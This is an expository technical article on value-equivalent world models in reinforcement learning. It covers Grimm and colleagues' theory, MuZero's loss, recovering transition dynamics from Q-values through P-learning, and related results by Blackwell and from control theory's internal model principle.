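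In seven of the 13 tested combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems the planner had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The predicted cost barely distinguished good plans from bad ones. Restricting each action to the range in the training data reduced this failure rate on the wall task from 52% to 37%, but didn't help on a robot-arm task, where most bad plans combined ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicted.

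Tian and colleagues then trained a small network to infer the actions connecting two successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match its estimate. Because each prediction covers five actions, the network only estimates their sum. This raised the final success rate on the wall task from 39% to 76%. Some of the failures came from incorrect position labels in the training data, and a model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%.

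## Why all policies under one reward still leave many models

The tests so far compared a model with the environment after a single Bellman update. A planner applies many updates in a row, and in 2021 Grimm and colleagues extended the comparison to match. A model is order-k value equivalent if k successive updates give the same result in the model as in the environment:

T̃_π^k v = T_π^k v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V

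T_π^k v is the result of applying T_π k times, starting from v. Order 1 is the original definition. At higher orders, only the final result has to match, so the intermediate steps can be wrong.

### Matching after k updates

Suppose an environment has two states, one action and no reward, and the action always swaps the states. An incorrect model predicts that the agent stays where it is. For v = (1, 0), one update gives (0, γ) in the environment and (γ, 0) in the model. After two updates both give (γ², 0), because two swaps return the agent to its starting state. The model therefore fails the order-1 test on v but passes the order-2 test for every value function.

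A model that passes at order k also passes at every multiple of k, provided that updating a function in V always gives another function in V. Four updates, for example, are two updates done twice. If the model is right about any two updates, it is right about the first pair, and then about the second pair, which starts from a function that is also in V. So replacing k by a multiple of k never removes a model, and in some environments it adds some. (Longer goals have the opposite effect and tighten the demand on an agent, as a later section explains.)

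Increasing k to a value that is not a multiple of the old one can remove models. "Stay" passes at order 2 but fails at order 3, because three swaps have the same effect as one. Every model in the set for the greatest common divisor of two orders belongs to both orders' sets, but other models can too, so the intersection can be larger than the 2021 paper describes. Suppose the agent moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it remains, and a model predicts a jump from 1 straight to 3. Both the model and the environment put the agent in state 3 after two steps and after three, so the model passes at orders 2 and 3, but it fails at order 1.

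### Proper value equivalence

As k grows, T_π^k v approaches the value function v_π whatever the starting function v. In the limit the functions drop out of the definition, which leaves proper value equivalence:

ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in Π

where ṽ_π is the policy's value function in the model.

Without rewards, every value in the two-state environment is 0, so every transition model is properly value equivalent. At finite orders, the test on all functions admits only "swap" at odd orders and both "swap" and "stay" at even ones. The set of models suddenly grows at the limit because a finite-order test still rejects models for tiny disagreements. With γ = 0.9, 100 updates still leave v with about 0.00003 of its original influence.

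An agent cannot run infinitely many updates to check a model, and it doesn't have to. Grimm and colleagues prove that proper value equivalence is the same as passing a one-step test on each policy's own value function:

T̃_π v_π = v_π for every policy π in Π

The test works because the update T̃_π leaves only one function unchanged, the policy's value function in the model, ṽ_π. If it leaves v_π unchanged, then ṽ_π = v_π. For example, suppose the agent in the two-state environment receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves state 1. With γ = 0.9, the two states have values 5.26 and 4.74. A "stay" model with rewards of 0.526 and 0.474 per step has the wrong movements and rewards, but it passes the test and gives the right values, since 0.526 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.26 and 0.474 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.74.

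The test is much weaker than order-one equivalence on the same functions. Ten policies and their ten value functions give 100 conditions per state if the model must be correct for every pairing of policy and function, but ten if it must be correct for each policy only on that policy's own value function. The test also removes the need to choose the functions in advance, which was the drawback of the original definition.

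### Why such a model is enough for planning

A model that has the correct value for every policy leads to an optimal plan, because it ranks the policies correctly. Correct values for the deterministic policies are enough, because some deterministic policy is always optimal, and an optimal stochastic policy only mixes actions that optimal deterministic policies take.

Leaving out a single deterministic policy can break this guarantee. In the three-cell corridor, the only optimal policy is to go down from every cell. An otherwise correct model in which going down from cell 1 leaves the agent in cell 1 still gives the other seven deterministic policies their correct values. Three of them go down from cell 1, but they go up from cell 2 or cell 3, so they earn nothing from cell 1 in the environment either. In this model no policy earns anything from cell 1, so a planner has no reason to go down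 there, and it loses a value of 0.81 if it goes up. Leaving out a bad policy can do similar harm, because the model may then assign it too high a value. Grimm and colleagues conclude that, without further information about the environment, all deterministic policies together are the smallest set that guarantees a good plan.

Requiring the model to give the right values for random policies too is a stricter demand, but it doesn't improve the plan. In an example from Grimm and colleagues, there are three states in a row and two actions, left and right. Going left from state 1 or state 2 puts the agent in state 1 and earns 1, and no other move earns anything. The model differs from the environment in one way: going right from state 2 leads to state 3 only half the time, and otherwise the agent stays in state 2. Under a deterministic policy that goes right from state 2, the agent can never get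 back to state 1 from states 2 and 3, so both have value 0 in the model and in the environment. Under a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability in every state, the agent can get back. With γ = 0.9, state 2 then has value 3.45 in the environment and 4.08 in the model.

The larger set of models is useful to an agent with limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues tested this in a Four Rooms grid with 104 squares, where the agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time. They limited the rank of each action's transition matrix, which is its number of independent rows, and lowered the limit from the full 104 to 20. They trained models on 100,000 policies that were either all deterministic or partly random. As capacity fell, the models trained on deterministic policies led to better plans than those trained on partly random ones.

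### MuZero's loss and the Atari experiment

The one-step test needs v_π, which a learning agent doesn't know yet. It can use its current estimate v instead, because the model's error on v_π is at most

(γ^k + γ^n) × (largest error of v) + (largest gap between T_π^n v and T̃_π^k v)

Value learning reduces the error of v, and the agent can estimate the gap from recorded transitions. The number of updates in the environment, n, may differ from the number in the model, k.

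MuZero does something close to this. From each recorded state it runs its model for K steps along the actions that the agent actually took. At every step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, and the predicted value with a target made of the next n real rewards plus a discounted value estimate. Grimm and colleagues show that, for the policy π that collected the data,

C × (average loss) ≥ ‖v_π − T̃_π^K v_π‖²

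for some constant C, where the norm averages over the states that π visits. Their version of the loss uses squared errors where MuZero uses cross-entropy, omits the term for predicting actions, and treats the value estimates from search as equal to the network's. It also assumes that the largest value error in any state is at most g times the average error over the visited states.

The bound is loose. C depends on g, γ, K and n, and it is about 4,800 when γ = 0.997, K = 5, n = 10 and g is 1, its lowest possible value. At that value of C, a loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the model's five-step update is off by no more than 6.9 on average.

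Another problem arises in random environments if the model samples its next state, which MuZero's original model does not do. *λ-models* (2023) proves that even if the transition model is exact, minimizing the loss does not give the correct value function, and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves a similar result. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. The sampled state and the real one differ half the time, so correct values give an average squared error of 50. Predicting 5 for both states gives 25. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the values too close together. Grimm's inequality still holds, but a model with the right values no longer achieves the lowest possible loss.

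The inequality also covers only the current policy, but the guarantee for planning requires covering all deterministic policies. This fits He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's predictions get worse for action sequences its policy rarely takes. A model trained on one value function learns only what that value depends on. When Vakalis tied the single reward to the distractor in the images instead of the hidden numbers, a readout recovered the distractor well (R² = 0.87).

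Grimm and colleagues therefore added past policies to MuZero's loss. Their agent saved its policy and value function every 50 updates and kept the last 128 copies. The model had to predict the values of these old policies too. Because the current policy had collected the rewards, the loss included a correction. They trained the modified and unmodified agents for 500 million frames on each of 57 Atari games, with three random seeds, and averaged results over the last 200 episodes.

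The modified agent scored higher in 32 games, lower in 21, and the same in the other four. A signed-rank test on the scores gave p = 0.044. Some differences were large. The score on Road Runner rose from about 152,000 to 572,000, and the one on Wizard of Wor fell from about 79,000 to 54,000. This is modest evidence, since the number of stored policies and the saving interval were tuned on Ms. Pac-Man, one of the 57 games. It is also unclear from the experiment whether the agent gained from a better model or simply from having more to predict during training.

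### What stays free

The one-step test shows exactly what a properly value equivalent model can get wrong. Assume that the agent knows the rewards and that the task set contains only deterministic policies. For a state s and an action a, let d(s′) be the model's probability of next state s′ minus the true one. If a policy π chooses a in s, its test in that state reduces to

Σ_s′ d(s′) v_π(s′) = 0

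Only policies that choose action a in state s constrain the model's transition probabilities for a in s. Those probabilities can therefore change in any way that keeps the expected next value the same for each of those policies, as long as they stay non-negative and sum to one. The model can have such errors for several states and actions at once, because each policy constrains only one action per state.

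If all rewards are 0, every v_π is 0 and the transition probabilities can take any values, however many policies the task set contains. The corridor is less extreme. The table shows what a model can predict if its rewards are right and it gives the correct value for all eight deterministic policies.

| Move | True result | Results a model can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Down from cell 1 | cell 2 | cell 2 only |
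| Down from cell 2 | cell 3 | cell 3 only |
| Down from cell 3 | bottom exit | either exit |
| Up from cell 1 | top exit | either exit or cell 1 |
| Up from cell 2 | cell 1 | anything except cell 3 |
| Up from cell 3 | cell 2 | anything |

The model's predictions are almost fully determined for moves toward the reward and mostly free for moves away from it. The prediction for going up from cell 3 is completely free because the agent can only earn the reward by going down from there. A policy that goes up from cell 3 is worth 0 in every cell, so any prediction passes its test.

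Value-equivalent models can also differ on parts of the state that affect no value, such as the lamp on the corridor wall. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a variable doesn't affect the value of any policy in the task set, a model can get that variable's dynamics wrong and still be properly value equivalent.

A model in which the lamp never changes is not admissible if the task set includes every policy. Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 with a green lamp and follows the policy "down if the lamp is green, up if it is red". The true lamp changes at every step, so the agent moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever, and the state has value 0. In the model, the agent goes straight down to the exit, and the state has value 0.9. The model still does no harm to planning, since the best policy ignores the lamp.

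### When all policies do determine the model

According to the 2021 paper, the set of models does not, in general, shrink to one even if the task set contains all policies. This is true of some environments but too strong as a general claim. The reason comes from a result in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). If policies differ only in what they do in one state x, their value functions all lie on a straight line.

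The line's direction is the expected discounted number of visits to x from each starting state. Suppose a policy chooses a in s, and every other state has an alternative action with a different value. Switching to the alternative in one state at a time moves the value function along |S| − 1 different lines. A model that is right about all these policies must give the right expected value for each direction.

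These |S| − 1 directions are independent of one another and of the constant function. The discounted visits to all states sum to 1/(1 − γ), so writing the constant function in terms of visits requires the visits to s, which are not among the directions. Together with the constant function, the directions span all functions of the state, so an admissible model must have the correct probabilities after action a in s. The correct reward then follows from the value of any one of the policies. This argument is not in the 2021 paper. In an environment with at least two actions per state and randomly drawn rewards and transition probabilities, the condition holds with probability one, and a single reward is enough.

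The condition appears to hold in Four Rooms, where the choice of direction matters in nearly every square. Yet Grimm and colleagues found a wide range of models there. For each of the orders 1, 30, 40, 50 and 60 and for proper value equivalence, they trained 120 models from random starting points for 500,000 iterations. They projected the models onto two dimensions and measured how far apart they were, and the spread grew with the order. In a properly value equivalent model picked at random, the agent often moved diagonally, which the environment doesn't allow.

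If the condition holds, these models cannot be exactly equivalent to the environment. The researchers picked the training policies at random, about half of them deterministic, and the only reward was in one corner. The value functions were therefore probably similar, and a model could be nearly right about all of them while getting many transitions wrong. The tests would then be distinct but nearly redundant, like the function (10, 4, 0.1) in the earlier example, and a finite training run would stop at many different models.

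In other environments, more policies do not help even with perfect measurement. The condition fails wherever no choice makes a difference, for example in a state that the agent can never leave. Letcher and colleagues use such states to show that Q-values for one reward can leave the transition probabilities undetermined, even if they cover every policy and every discount factor. (A Q-value is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on.)

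Suppose that from a starting state, an action keeps the agent there with probability 0.4 and leads to each of three permanent states with probability 0.2. These states give rewards of 0, 1 and 3 per step, respectively. A model with probabilities 0.1, 0.35 and 0.15 for the three states gives the same expected reward per step after leaving, since 0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8. Every policy therefore has the same value in the model as in the environment, at every discount factor. For any single reward function, some shift in probability among the three states leaves all the values unchanged, so adding policies cannot rule out every incorrect model. Distinguishing this model from the environment requires a different reward function, such as one that rewards only the first permanent state, which the agent reaches half as often in the model.

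## Adding rewards until only the true transitions remain

A single reward function can leave several models standing even if the task set contains every policy. More reward functions remove them. The simplest case is an agent that follows one policy π under all of them. Let P_π be the matrix of next-state probabilities under π, averaged over the actions π takes, and let r(s) be the reward for leaving state s. The value function then satisfies v_π = r + γP_π v_π, and solving for it gives

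v_π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. Peter Dayan introduced the inverse matrix in 1993 as the successor representation, written here as Ψ_π. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s. Rewards play no part in it, so an agent that knows Ψ_π can evaluate π under a new reward function with one multiplication. According to Murphy, this combines the speed of model-free methods with the flexibility of model-based ones. The drawback, as *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) points out, is that any change in the transition probabilities changes the matrix, so the agent has to update it.

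### One policy under many rewards

In the earlier two-state swap environment with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 gave the values 5.26 and 4.74. They form the first column of Ψ_π. A reward of 1 for leaving state 2 instead gives the second column, 4.74 and 5.26. A model that gives the right values under both rewards therefore has the right Ψ_π, and rearranging the definition gives the transition probabilities:

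P_π = (I − Ψ_π⁻¹) / γ

Here the result is the swap matrix, with 0 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The "stay" model passed the test in the previous section only because its rewards were also wrong. With the right rewards, its values would be 10 and 0.

Any |S| linearly independent reward functions determine Ψ_π, even if they don't each single out one state. If these rewards are the columns of a matrix R and their value functions are the columns of V, then V = Ψ_π R, so Ψ_π = V R⁻¹. If no nontrivial weighted sum of the rewards is constant, |S| − 1 of them are enough, because a constant reward of 1 has the value 1/(1 − γ) under every model. In the example, each row of Ψ_π sums to 10, so the first column determines the second.

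This test determines only P_π, the transition probabilities averaged over the policy's actions, no matter how many rewards the task set contains. As with any single policy, the transitions for actions that π never takes stay unconstrained.

Q-values close this gap because each one covers a freely chosen first action before the policy π takes over. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) describes a version of the successor representation that counts visits after taking action a in state s, which gives the Q-values for any reward function of the state. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) shows that this matrix is always invertible if both its rows and its columns stand for state–action pairs. Inverting it gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) of moving from one pair to another, and summing over a′ leaves p(s′ | s, a) for every action, including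 those that π never takes.

### A system of equations for the next state

An agent that learns to reach many goals usually has a different policy for each, so one successor matrix no longer describes it. Letcher and colleagues studied this case in June 2026. They call each reward function a goal. The agent receives the reward r(s′, g) when it arrives in s′, and it has a Q-value for every state, action and goal.

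Arriving in a state is worth the reward there plus the discounted value of continuing:

M(g, s′) = r(s′, g) + γ v_g(s′)

A Q-value is the average of these arrival values over the possible next states. If M is the table with one row per goal and one column per state (not the collection of models from earlier sections), the Bellman equation becomes

M P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

for each state and action. Anyone who knows the agent's Q-values, policies and rewards can compute M and Q(s, a). The unknown is P(s, a), the column of next-state probabilities.

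Letcher and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deterministic maze and a single goal cell. A state d steps from the goal has an arrival value of γ^d, so all states at the same distance have the same column in M. In a corridor of five cells with the goal in the middle and γ = 0.9, cells 1 and 5 both have an arrival value of 0.81, so the Q-values are the same whether going left from cell 2 leads to cell 1 or to cell 5. If the agent also learns to reach cell 1, cells 1 and 5 have arrival values of 1 and 0.656 for the new goal, and only the correct model fits both sets of Q-values.

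### P-learning

Q-learning, the standard model-free method, adjusts Q-values until they satisfy the Bellman equation for the environment. Letcher and colleagues reverse this in a method that they call P-learning. It keeps the Q-values, policies and rewards fixed, and adjusts a model until the Bellman equation holds. For a table of probabilities, each step is

P ← P − α Mᵀ(M P − Q)

where α is the step size. In the three-state example, suppose one goal has arrival values (10, 4, 0) and the Q-value is 6.2. If P starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the model predicts 4.67, which is too low. With α = 0.01, the first step adds 0.153 to the first entry and 0.061 to the second. The third entry stays the same because its arrival value is 0.

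Letcher and colleagues prove that, if α is small enough, the steps converge to

P_∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M) P₀

where P₀ is the starting guess and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which acts as an ordinary inverse as far as M has one. The first term is what the Q-values determine. The second is the part of the starting guess that no goal tests, so it measures the freedom that remains. In the example, the guess (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) leads to (0.466, 0.386, 0.333), while (0, 0, 1) leads to (0.534, 0.214, 1). Both give exactly 6.2. When M has |S| independent rows, M⁺M is the identity matrix, the second term disappears, and every starting guess leads to the same answer.

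Neither result sums to 1, because the basic steps don't keep P a valid set of probabilities. A variant moves P back to the nearest valid probabilities after each step. For large environments, P-learning trains a neural network whose output is always valid. It samples next states from the model and needs no further data from the environment.

### How many goals give a unique model

If the environment is finite and deterministic, and the model must be deterministic too, the only unknown for each state and action is the next state. It is the state whose column in M matches Q(s, a), so it is unique if no two columns are equal. A single goal is enough to ensure this for almost any reward function, whatever the agent's policy. The maze is an exception because a reward in a single cell can give several cells the same arrival value. Adding a little random noise to each cell's reward removes the ties.

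The restriction to deterministic models is essential. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 have arrival values of 10, 4 and 0, and an action has a Q-value of 4. A deterministic model fits only if the action leads to state 2, but a stochastic model in which it leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and state 3 with probability 0.6 fits equally well.

Others had already recovered next states from values. In *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, Adamczyk (2025) rearranged the Bellman equation for a deterministic environment to find the next state from the values for one reward. His method assumes that distant states have clearly different values, which Letcher and colleagues say is rarely true in practice. *World Value Functions* (2022) solved Bellman equations for the transition probabilities using values for many goal states. When the values weren't close to optimal, the method still worked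 if it considered only neighbouring cells as goals and next states. Using the inferred model for planning from the start of training did harm because the values were still wrong.

When transitions are random, the theorem requires at least |S| goals, |S| of which have linearly independent reward functions. One goal per state meets this condition. The result then holds for almost every set of policies and all but finitely many discount factors. Exceptions are possible because each goal has its own policy, which can make the rows of M linearly dependent. If the agent uses the same policy for all goals, M is always invertible, as with the successor representation.

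Letcher and colleagues construct an exception with three states, where each action takes the agent to a state of its choice and γ = 1/√2. M has no inverse, but the environment is still identifiable. Any two sets of numbers that give the same Q-values differ by a multiple of (1, −0.707, −0.707), which doesn't sum to zero, so only one of them can meet the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. That requirement also explains why |S| − 1 goals are usually enough.

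The theorem needs only one policy per goal, instead of the |A| policies in Grimm and colleagues' 2020 result, because the Q-values already cover every action.

### Continuous states

In a continuous environment, which has infinitely many next states, the results depend on the kind of goal. An indicator goal gives a reward of 1 within a distance σ of a target point and 0 elsewhere. A Gaussian goal gives a reward that falls off smoothly with distance from the target. In the table, d is the dimension of the state.

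| Environment | Goals | How many are enough | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Indicator | Every point within σ of the state space | Episode ends at the goal |
| Deterministic | Gaussian | A finite number, growing very fast with d | Episode ends near the goal; narrow rewards |
| Deterministic | Gaussian | Almost any 2d + 1 | Same policy for all goals; very smooth values |
| Random | Gaussian | Every point in some region, however small | Same policy for all goals |
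| Random | Indicator | Every point within σ of the state space | Same policy for all goals |

For any two states x and y, the proof of the first row finds a target whose circle contains x but not y. Arriving in x earns 1 and ends the episode, while arriving in y earns nothing yet and so is worth at most γ. The two states therefore have different arrival values for some goal.

The number 2d + 1 comes from counting equations. Two states can be confused only if they have the same arrival value for every goal, which gives one equation per goal. A pair of states has 2d coordinates, so with more than 2d equations, usually no pair satisfies them all.

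In a random environment, the unknown is a distribution over a continuous space, and a finite number of goals cannot in general determine it. The expected reward from a Gaussian goal varies so smoothly with the target's position that its values in one small region determine its values everywhere. Letcher and colleagues leave open the case of a random continuous environment in which the agent has a different policy for each goal.

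### When the Q-values are only approximate

A trained agent's Q-values contain errors. Let ε be a bound on their total error, summed over all goals, for any state and action. In the deterministic finite case, the answer is still exactly right if

ε < Δ / (2(1 + γ|A|))

where Δ is the smallest total difference between two columns of M. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the total error must be less than about a tenth of Δ. The theorem as printed has the factor (1 + γ|A|) in the numerator, but the proof gives the formula above, and the printed version would contradict the rest of the theorem. The rest of it is a worst case: once ε reaches Δ/2, every method fails in some environment.

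In a random environment, the estimate is never exactly right, but its error grows at most in proportion to ε:

Σ_s′ |p̂(s′) − p(s′)| ≤ ‖M⁺‖ (1 + γ|A|) ε

The norm ‖M⁺‖ measures how much the inversion magnifies errors. It is large when some goals are almost redundant, like the function (10, 4, 0.1) in an earlier example. No method can guarantee an error below (1 + γ)ε/2 in the worst case.

For an agent with one policy and one indicator goal per state, the bound simplifies to 4ε/(1 − 2ε) for ε below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, the errors in the probabilities add up to at most 0.22. This requirement is strict because ε is the sum of the errors over all goals. In an environment with 68 states, the average error per goal would have to be below 0.001, although the Q-values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ).

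A unique model can also be inaccurate. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with at least |S| goals, almost every table of Q-values has exactly one best-fitting model, even if the Q-values are wrong. Early in training, P-learning can therefore find a unique model that differs greatly from the environment.

### Four Rooms with one, four and twenty goals

Letcher and colleagues tested the finite theorems in three versions of the 68-cell Four Rooms grid. They trained agents for 10 million steps with PQN, a simplified form of deep Q-learning, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. Then they extracted a model from the Q-values and used it to plan for two new goals that involved avoiding unsafe cells.

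| Version | What an action does | Training goals | Return on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Moves one cell in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes the chosen way half the time, and turns 90° left or right a quarter of the time each | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the deterministic version, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

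In the deterministic version, the rewards included random noise, as the theorem suggests, and the extracted model had no errors after 8 million steps. In the other two versions, only the target cell gave a reward.

The experiments needed far fewer goals than the 68 that the theorem for random environments requires. In the windy version, the extraction method was restricted to models in which the agent could only stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. This leaves five probabilities that sum to 1, so there were four unknowns, the same as the number of goals. The theorem for environments with known next states also gives four.

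The teleporting version had no such help, since the method had to include all 68 cells. But every action outside the four teleport cells has only one possible outcome, and the method accepted only valid probabilities. Under these conditions, a few goals can be enough, as in the earlier example of a line that touches the triangle at a corner. If an action always leads to one state, a different model fits the Q-values only if that state's column in M is a weighted average of other columns.

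These returns are also possible with a model that gets some transitions wrong. For one of the two new goals in the teleporting version, all four teleport cells were unsafe, and entering one ended the episode. An error about where the teleports lead would not lower the return on that goal.

### Reacher and MountainCar

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, and its state consists of two angles and two angular velocities. The agent has to move the arm's fingertip to a target. Letcher and colleagues trained the agent on only four targets, each one unit from the centre in one of the four main directions. The agent earned a reward when the fingertip came within 0.2 of the target, and velocity had no effect on the reward.

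The extracted model was much more accurate than the Q-values it came from. The squared error, relative to the spread of the true values, was 0.57 for the Q-values and 0.00012 for the model. One likely reason is that P-learning only fits next states that make the Q-values consistent with one another. If all the Q-values for a goal are too high by e, one side of the Bellman equation rises by e and the other by γe, so with γ = 0.99 the two sides differ by only 0.01e.

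The researchers then used only the extracted model to compute policies for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the centre, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of velocities. All three policies were close to optimal in the real simulation. The Q-values contain information about velocity, even though their rewards don't depend on it, because the arm's velocity affects where the fingertip goes next.

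MountainCar is a simpler task, in which a weak car has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. A model trained on four target positions had a relative error of 0.0067. Planning with this model worked well for new goals, such as reaching a certain speed or reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit that the fastest route would break.

A second agent, trained on four target speeds instead of positions, had almost the same model as the first. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, which suggests that the remaining errors came from something the experiments shared, such as the extraction method, and not from the choice of goals. Letcher and colleagues informally hypothesize that agents trained on a few goals that involve only some variables tend to encode all the variables those goals depend on.

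The theorem for indicator goals requires infinitely many of them in these environments, since they have to cover the whole state space. Four goals may have been enough in the experiments because each gives one equation for the next state, which has four unknowns in Reacher and two in MountainCar. Four equations can therefore usually determine the next state among nearby states. The theorem's guarantee also requires ruling out distant states with the same arrival values. In the experiments, the extraction network initially predicted that the state barely changes in one step, which made such distant solutions unlikely.

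### Better agents, better models

To test whether better agents contain better models, Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, from one to six layers and from 32 to 2,048 units per layer. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so higher-return agents almost always had more accurate models. Return also correlated (0.95) with how well the extracted model worked for planning toward new goals.

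The extraction method alone does not explain the accuracy, since the same method found worse models in weaker agents. The results don't show that a better model causes better performance, because network size varied across the agents and may have improved both. All 42 sizes were also tested on the same task, with the same four goals.

### What Q-values show that actions do not

Q-values measure how good each action is, while a policy only shows which one the agent prefers. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. The best policy for reaching any target cell is to walk straight toward it. That would also be true if the probability were 0.7, so an observer who saw only the robot's choices for every single-cell goal could not tell the two environments apart. But with γ = 0.9, the Q-value of stepping toward a target in the next cell is 0.989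 in the first environment and 0.959 in the second.

Q-values also cover the actions the agent rejects, so an observer can learn what those actions do without seeing the agent take them. With 68 goals, the Q-table for Four Rooms has 68 × 4 × 68 = 18,496 entries, slightly more than the 18,224 free parameters of its transition table. The theorem shows that, with few exceptions, these entries determine every transition probability. Learning accurate values for so many rewards takes more data than learning them for one reward.

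Recovering transition probabilities from choices alone requires more complex goals, in which the agent must meet many sub-goals in order. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that an optimal agent's choices on goals of depth 2n + 1 determine these probabilities up to an error that shrinks like (log n)/n. With exact Q-values, goals of reaching a single state are usually enough to recover the probabilities exactly.

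## Older theorems of the same form in statistics and control

Statisticians and control engineers proved similar results long before anyone trained a world model. Their theorems concern test results and the internal states of controllers rather than transition probabilities, but they also show that meeting a wider range of demands requires keeping more information.

### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

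Suppose half of a factory's machine parts are faulty, and an inspector can choose between two tests. The balanced test raises an alarm for 80% of faulty parts and 20% of sound ones. The strict test raises an alarm for 60% of faulty parts and no sound ones. After the test, she ships the part or scraps it. The table shows her average cost per part if she makes the best use of each test.

| Cost of shipping a faulty part | Cost of scrapping a sound part | Balanced test | Strict test |
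|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The tests do equally well on the first decision, but each does better on one of the others. This follows from the posterior probability that the part is faulty given the test result, which is 0.8 or 0.2 with the balanced test and 1 or 0.286 with the strict test. With the costs in the second row, scrapping is better than shipping only if the posterior is above 0.9, which happens only with the strict test. With the costs in the third row, shipping is better only if the posterior is below 0.25, which happens only with the balanced test.

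Suppose a clerk randomly misreports the balanced test's result a quarter of the time. The posteriors become 0.65 and 0.35, and the losses in the three rows rise to 0.35, 0.50 and 0.50. The clerk's report ties with the original result in the second row, but it can never do better, because anyone with the original result could add the same errors.

The clerk's report is a garbled version of the test. In general, a source B is a garbled version of a source A if there is a table of probabilities Q such that

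B(y | θ) = Σ_x Q(y | x) A(x | θ) for every θ

Here θ is the unknown fact (faulty or sound), A(x | θ) is the probability that source A gives result x, and Q must not depend on θ. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that if B is a garbled version of A, then A is at least as good as B for every decision problem. He also proved the converse when θ has two possible values, but left it open for more. Sherman and Stein then proved it for finitely many results, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

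Blackwell's 1951 paper gives a simple check for the case of two facts and two results. With even prior odds, test A is at least as good as test B exactly when the range between A's two posteriors contains both of B's. The ranges 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.286 to 1 overlap, but neither contains the other, so neither test is a garbled version of the other. Both ranges contain the clerk's posteriors, so the clerk's report is also a garbled version of the strict test.

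If one source is better for every decision, the inspector can choose it without knowing the costs in advance. Blackwell applied this to a survey testing whether two traits are independent or overlap by some other known amount. If the survey must sample from one of four groups, the people with or without each trait, the rarest group is always the best choice, whatever decision depends on the answer.

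Few pairs of sources are comparable in this way when there are more than two possible facts. Suppose a coin has two tails, is fair, or has two heads. A toss comes up heads with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, and a gauge gives a high reading with probability 0.49, 0.50 or 0.52. Although the toss seems far more informative, garbling it cannot reproduce the gauge, because a garbled toss must give the fair coin a probability halfway between the other two, and 0.50 is not halfway between 0.49 and 0.52. So the gauge must be better for some decision. One example is an even bet on whether the coin is fair, when the prior probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. After a toss, the probability that the coin is fair is still 1/2, while the gauge lets the gambler win 50.25% of the time.

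Blackwell's theorem therefore does not measure how much better one source is, or which is better for the decisions someone actually faces. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows the probabilities of the results and uses them optimally.

### The internal model principle

The demands on a controller are the signals it must follow or cancel. Suppose a cruise control has to hold a car's speed y at a target r on a steady slope. In suitable units, the speed changes at the rate −y + u + d, where u is the engine's push and d is the constant effect of the slope. The simplest controller sets u = Ke, where e = r − y is the error and K is a fixed gain. The speed then settles with an error of

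e = (r − d) / (1 + K)

With r = 20 and d = −2, the error is 2 for K = 10 and about 0.2 for K = 100. A higher gain reduces the error, but no finite gain removes it.

An integrator does remove it. The controller adds a stored number z to the push, so that u = Ke + z, and z grows at a rate proportional to the error. The system can therefore come to rest only when e = 0, at which point z is 22. If the engine later loses a tenth of its power, z rises to 24.4 and the error returns to zero, although the controller receives no information about the engine. The integrator holds its value when the error is zero, so it can generate a constant on its own, which is the kind of signal it has to cancel.

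Control engineers call the general result the internal model principle, after work by Francis and Wonham in the mid-1970s. The algebra behind it uses the Laplace transform, which turns a signal into a function of a variable s. The poles of this function, where it becomes infinite, describe the signal's behaviour. A constant has a pole at 0, and a sine wave of frequency ω has a pair of poles at ±iω. If the combined transfer function of the controller and the car is N(s)/D(s), the error is

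e(s) = r(s) × D(s) / (D(s) + N(s))

For the error to vanish, D(s) must cancel the poles of r(s), so it must contain a factor s for a constant and a factor s² + ω² for a sine wave. If the car's dynamics may change, the controller itself must contain these factors.

Each new class of signals adds to what the controller must contain. In an exercise in KTH's *Output regulation and internal model principle*, the controller must track a sine wave while rejecting an unknown constant disturbance. A robust solution needs at least three stored numbers, one for the constant and two for the sine wave, and a second frequency would raise the total to five. According to *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017), the controller must include all the unstable dynamics of the signal generator, even if there are no disturbances and it only has to follow a reference. "Unstable" here covers constants and sine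 waves, because they do not die out.

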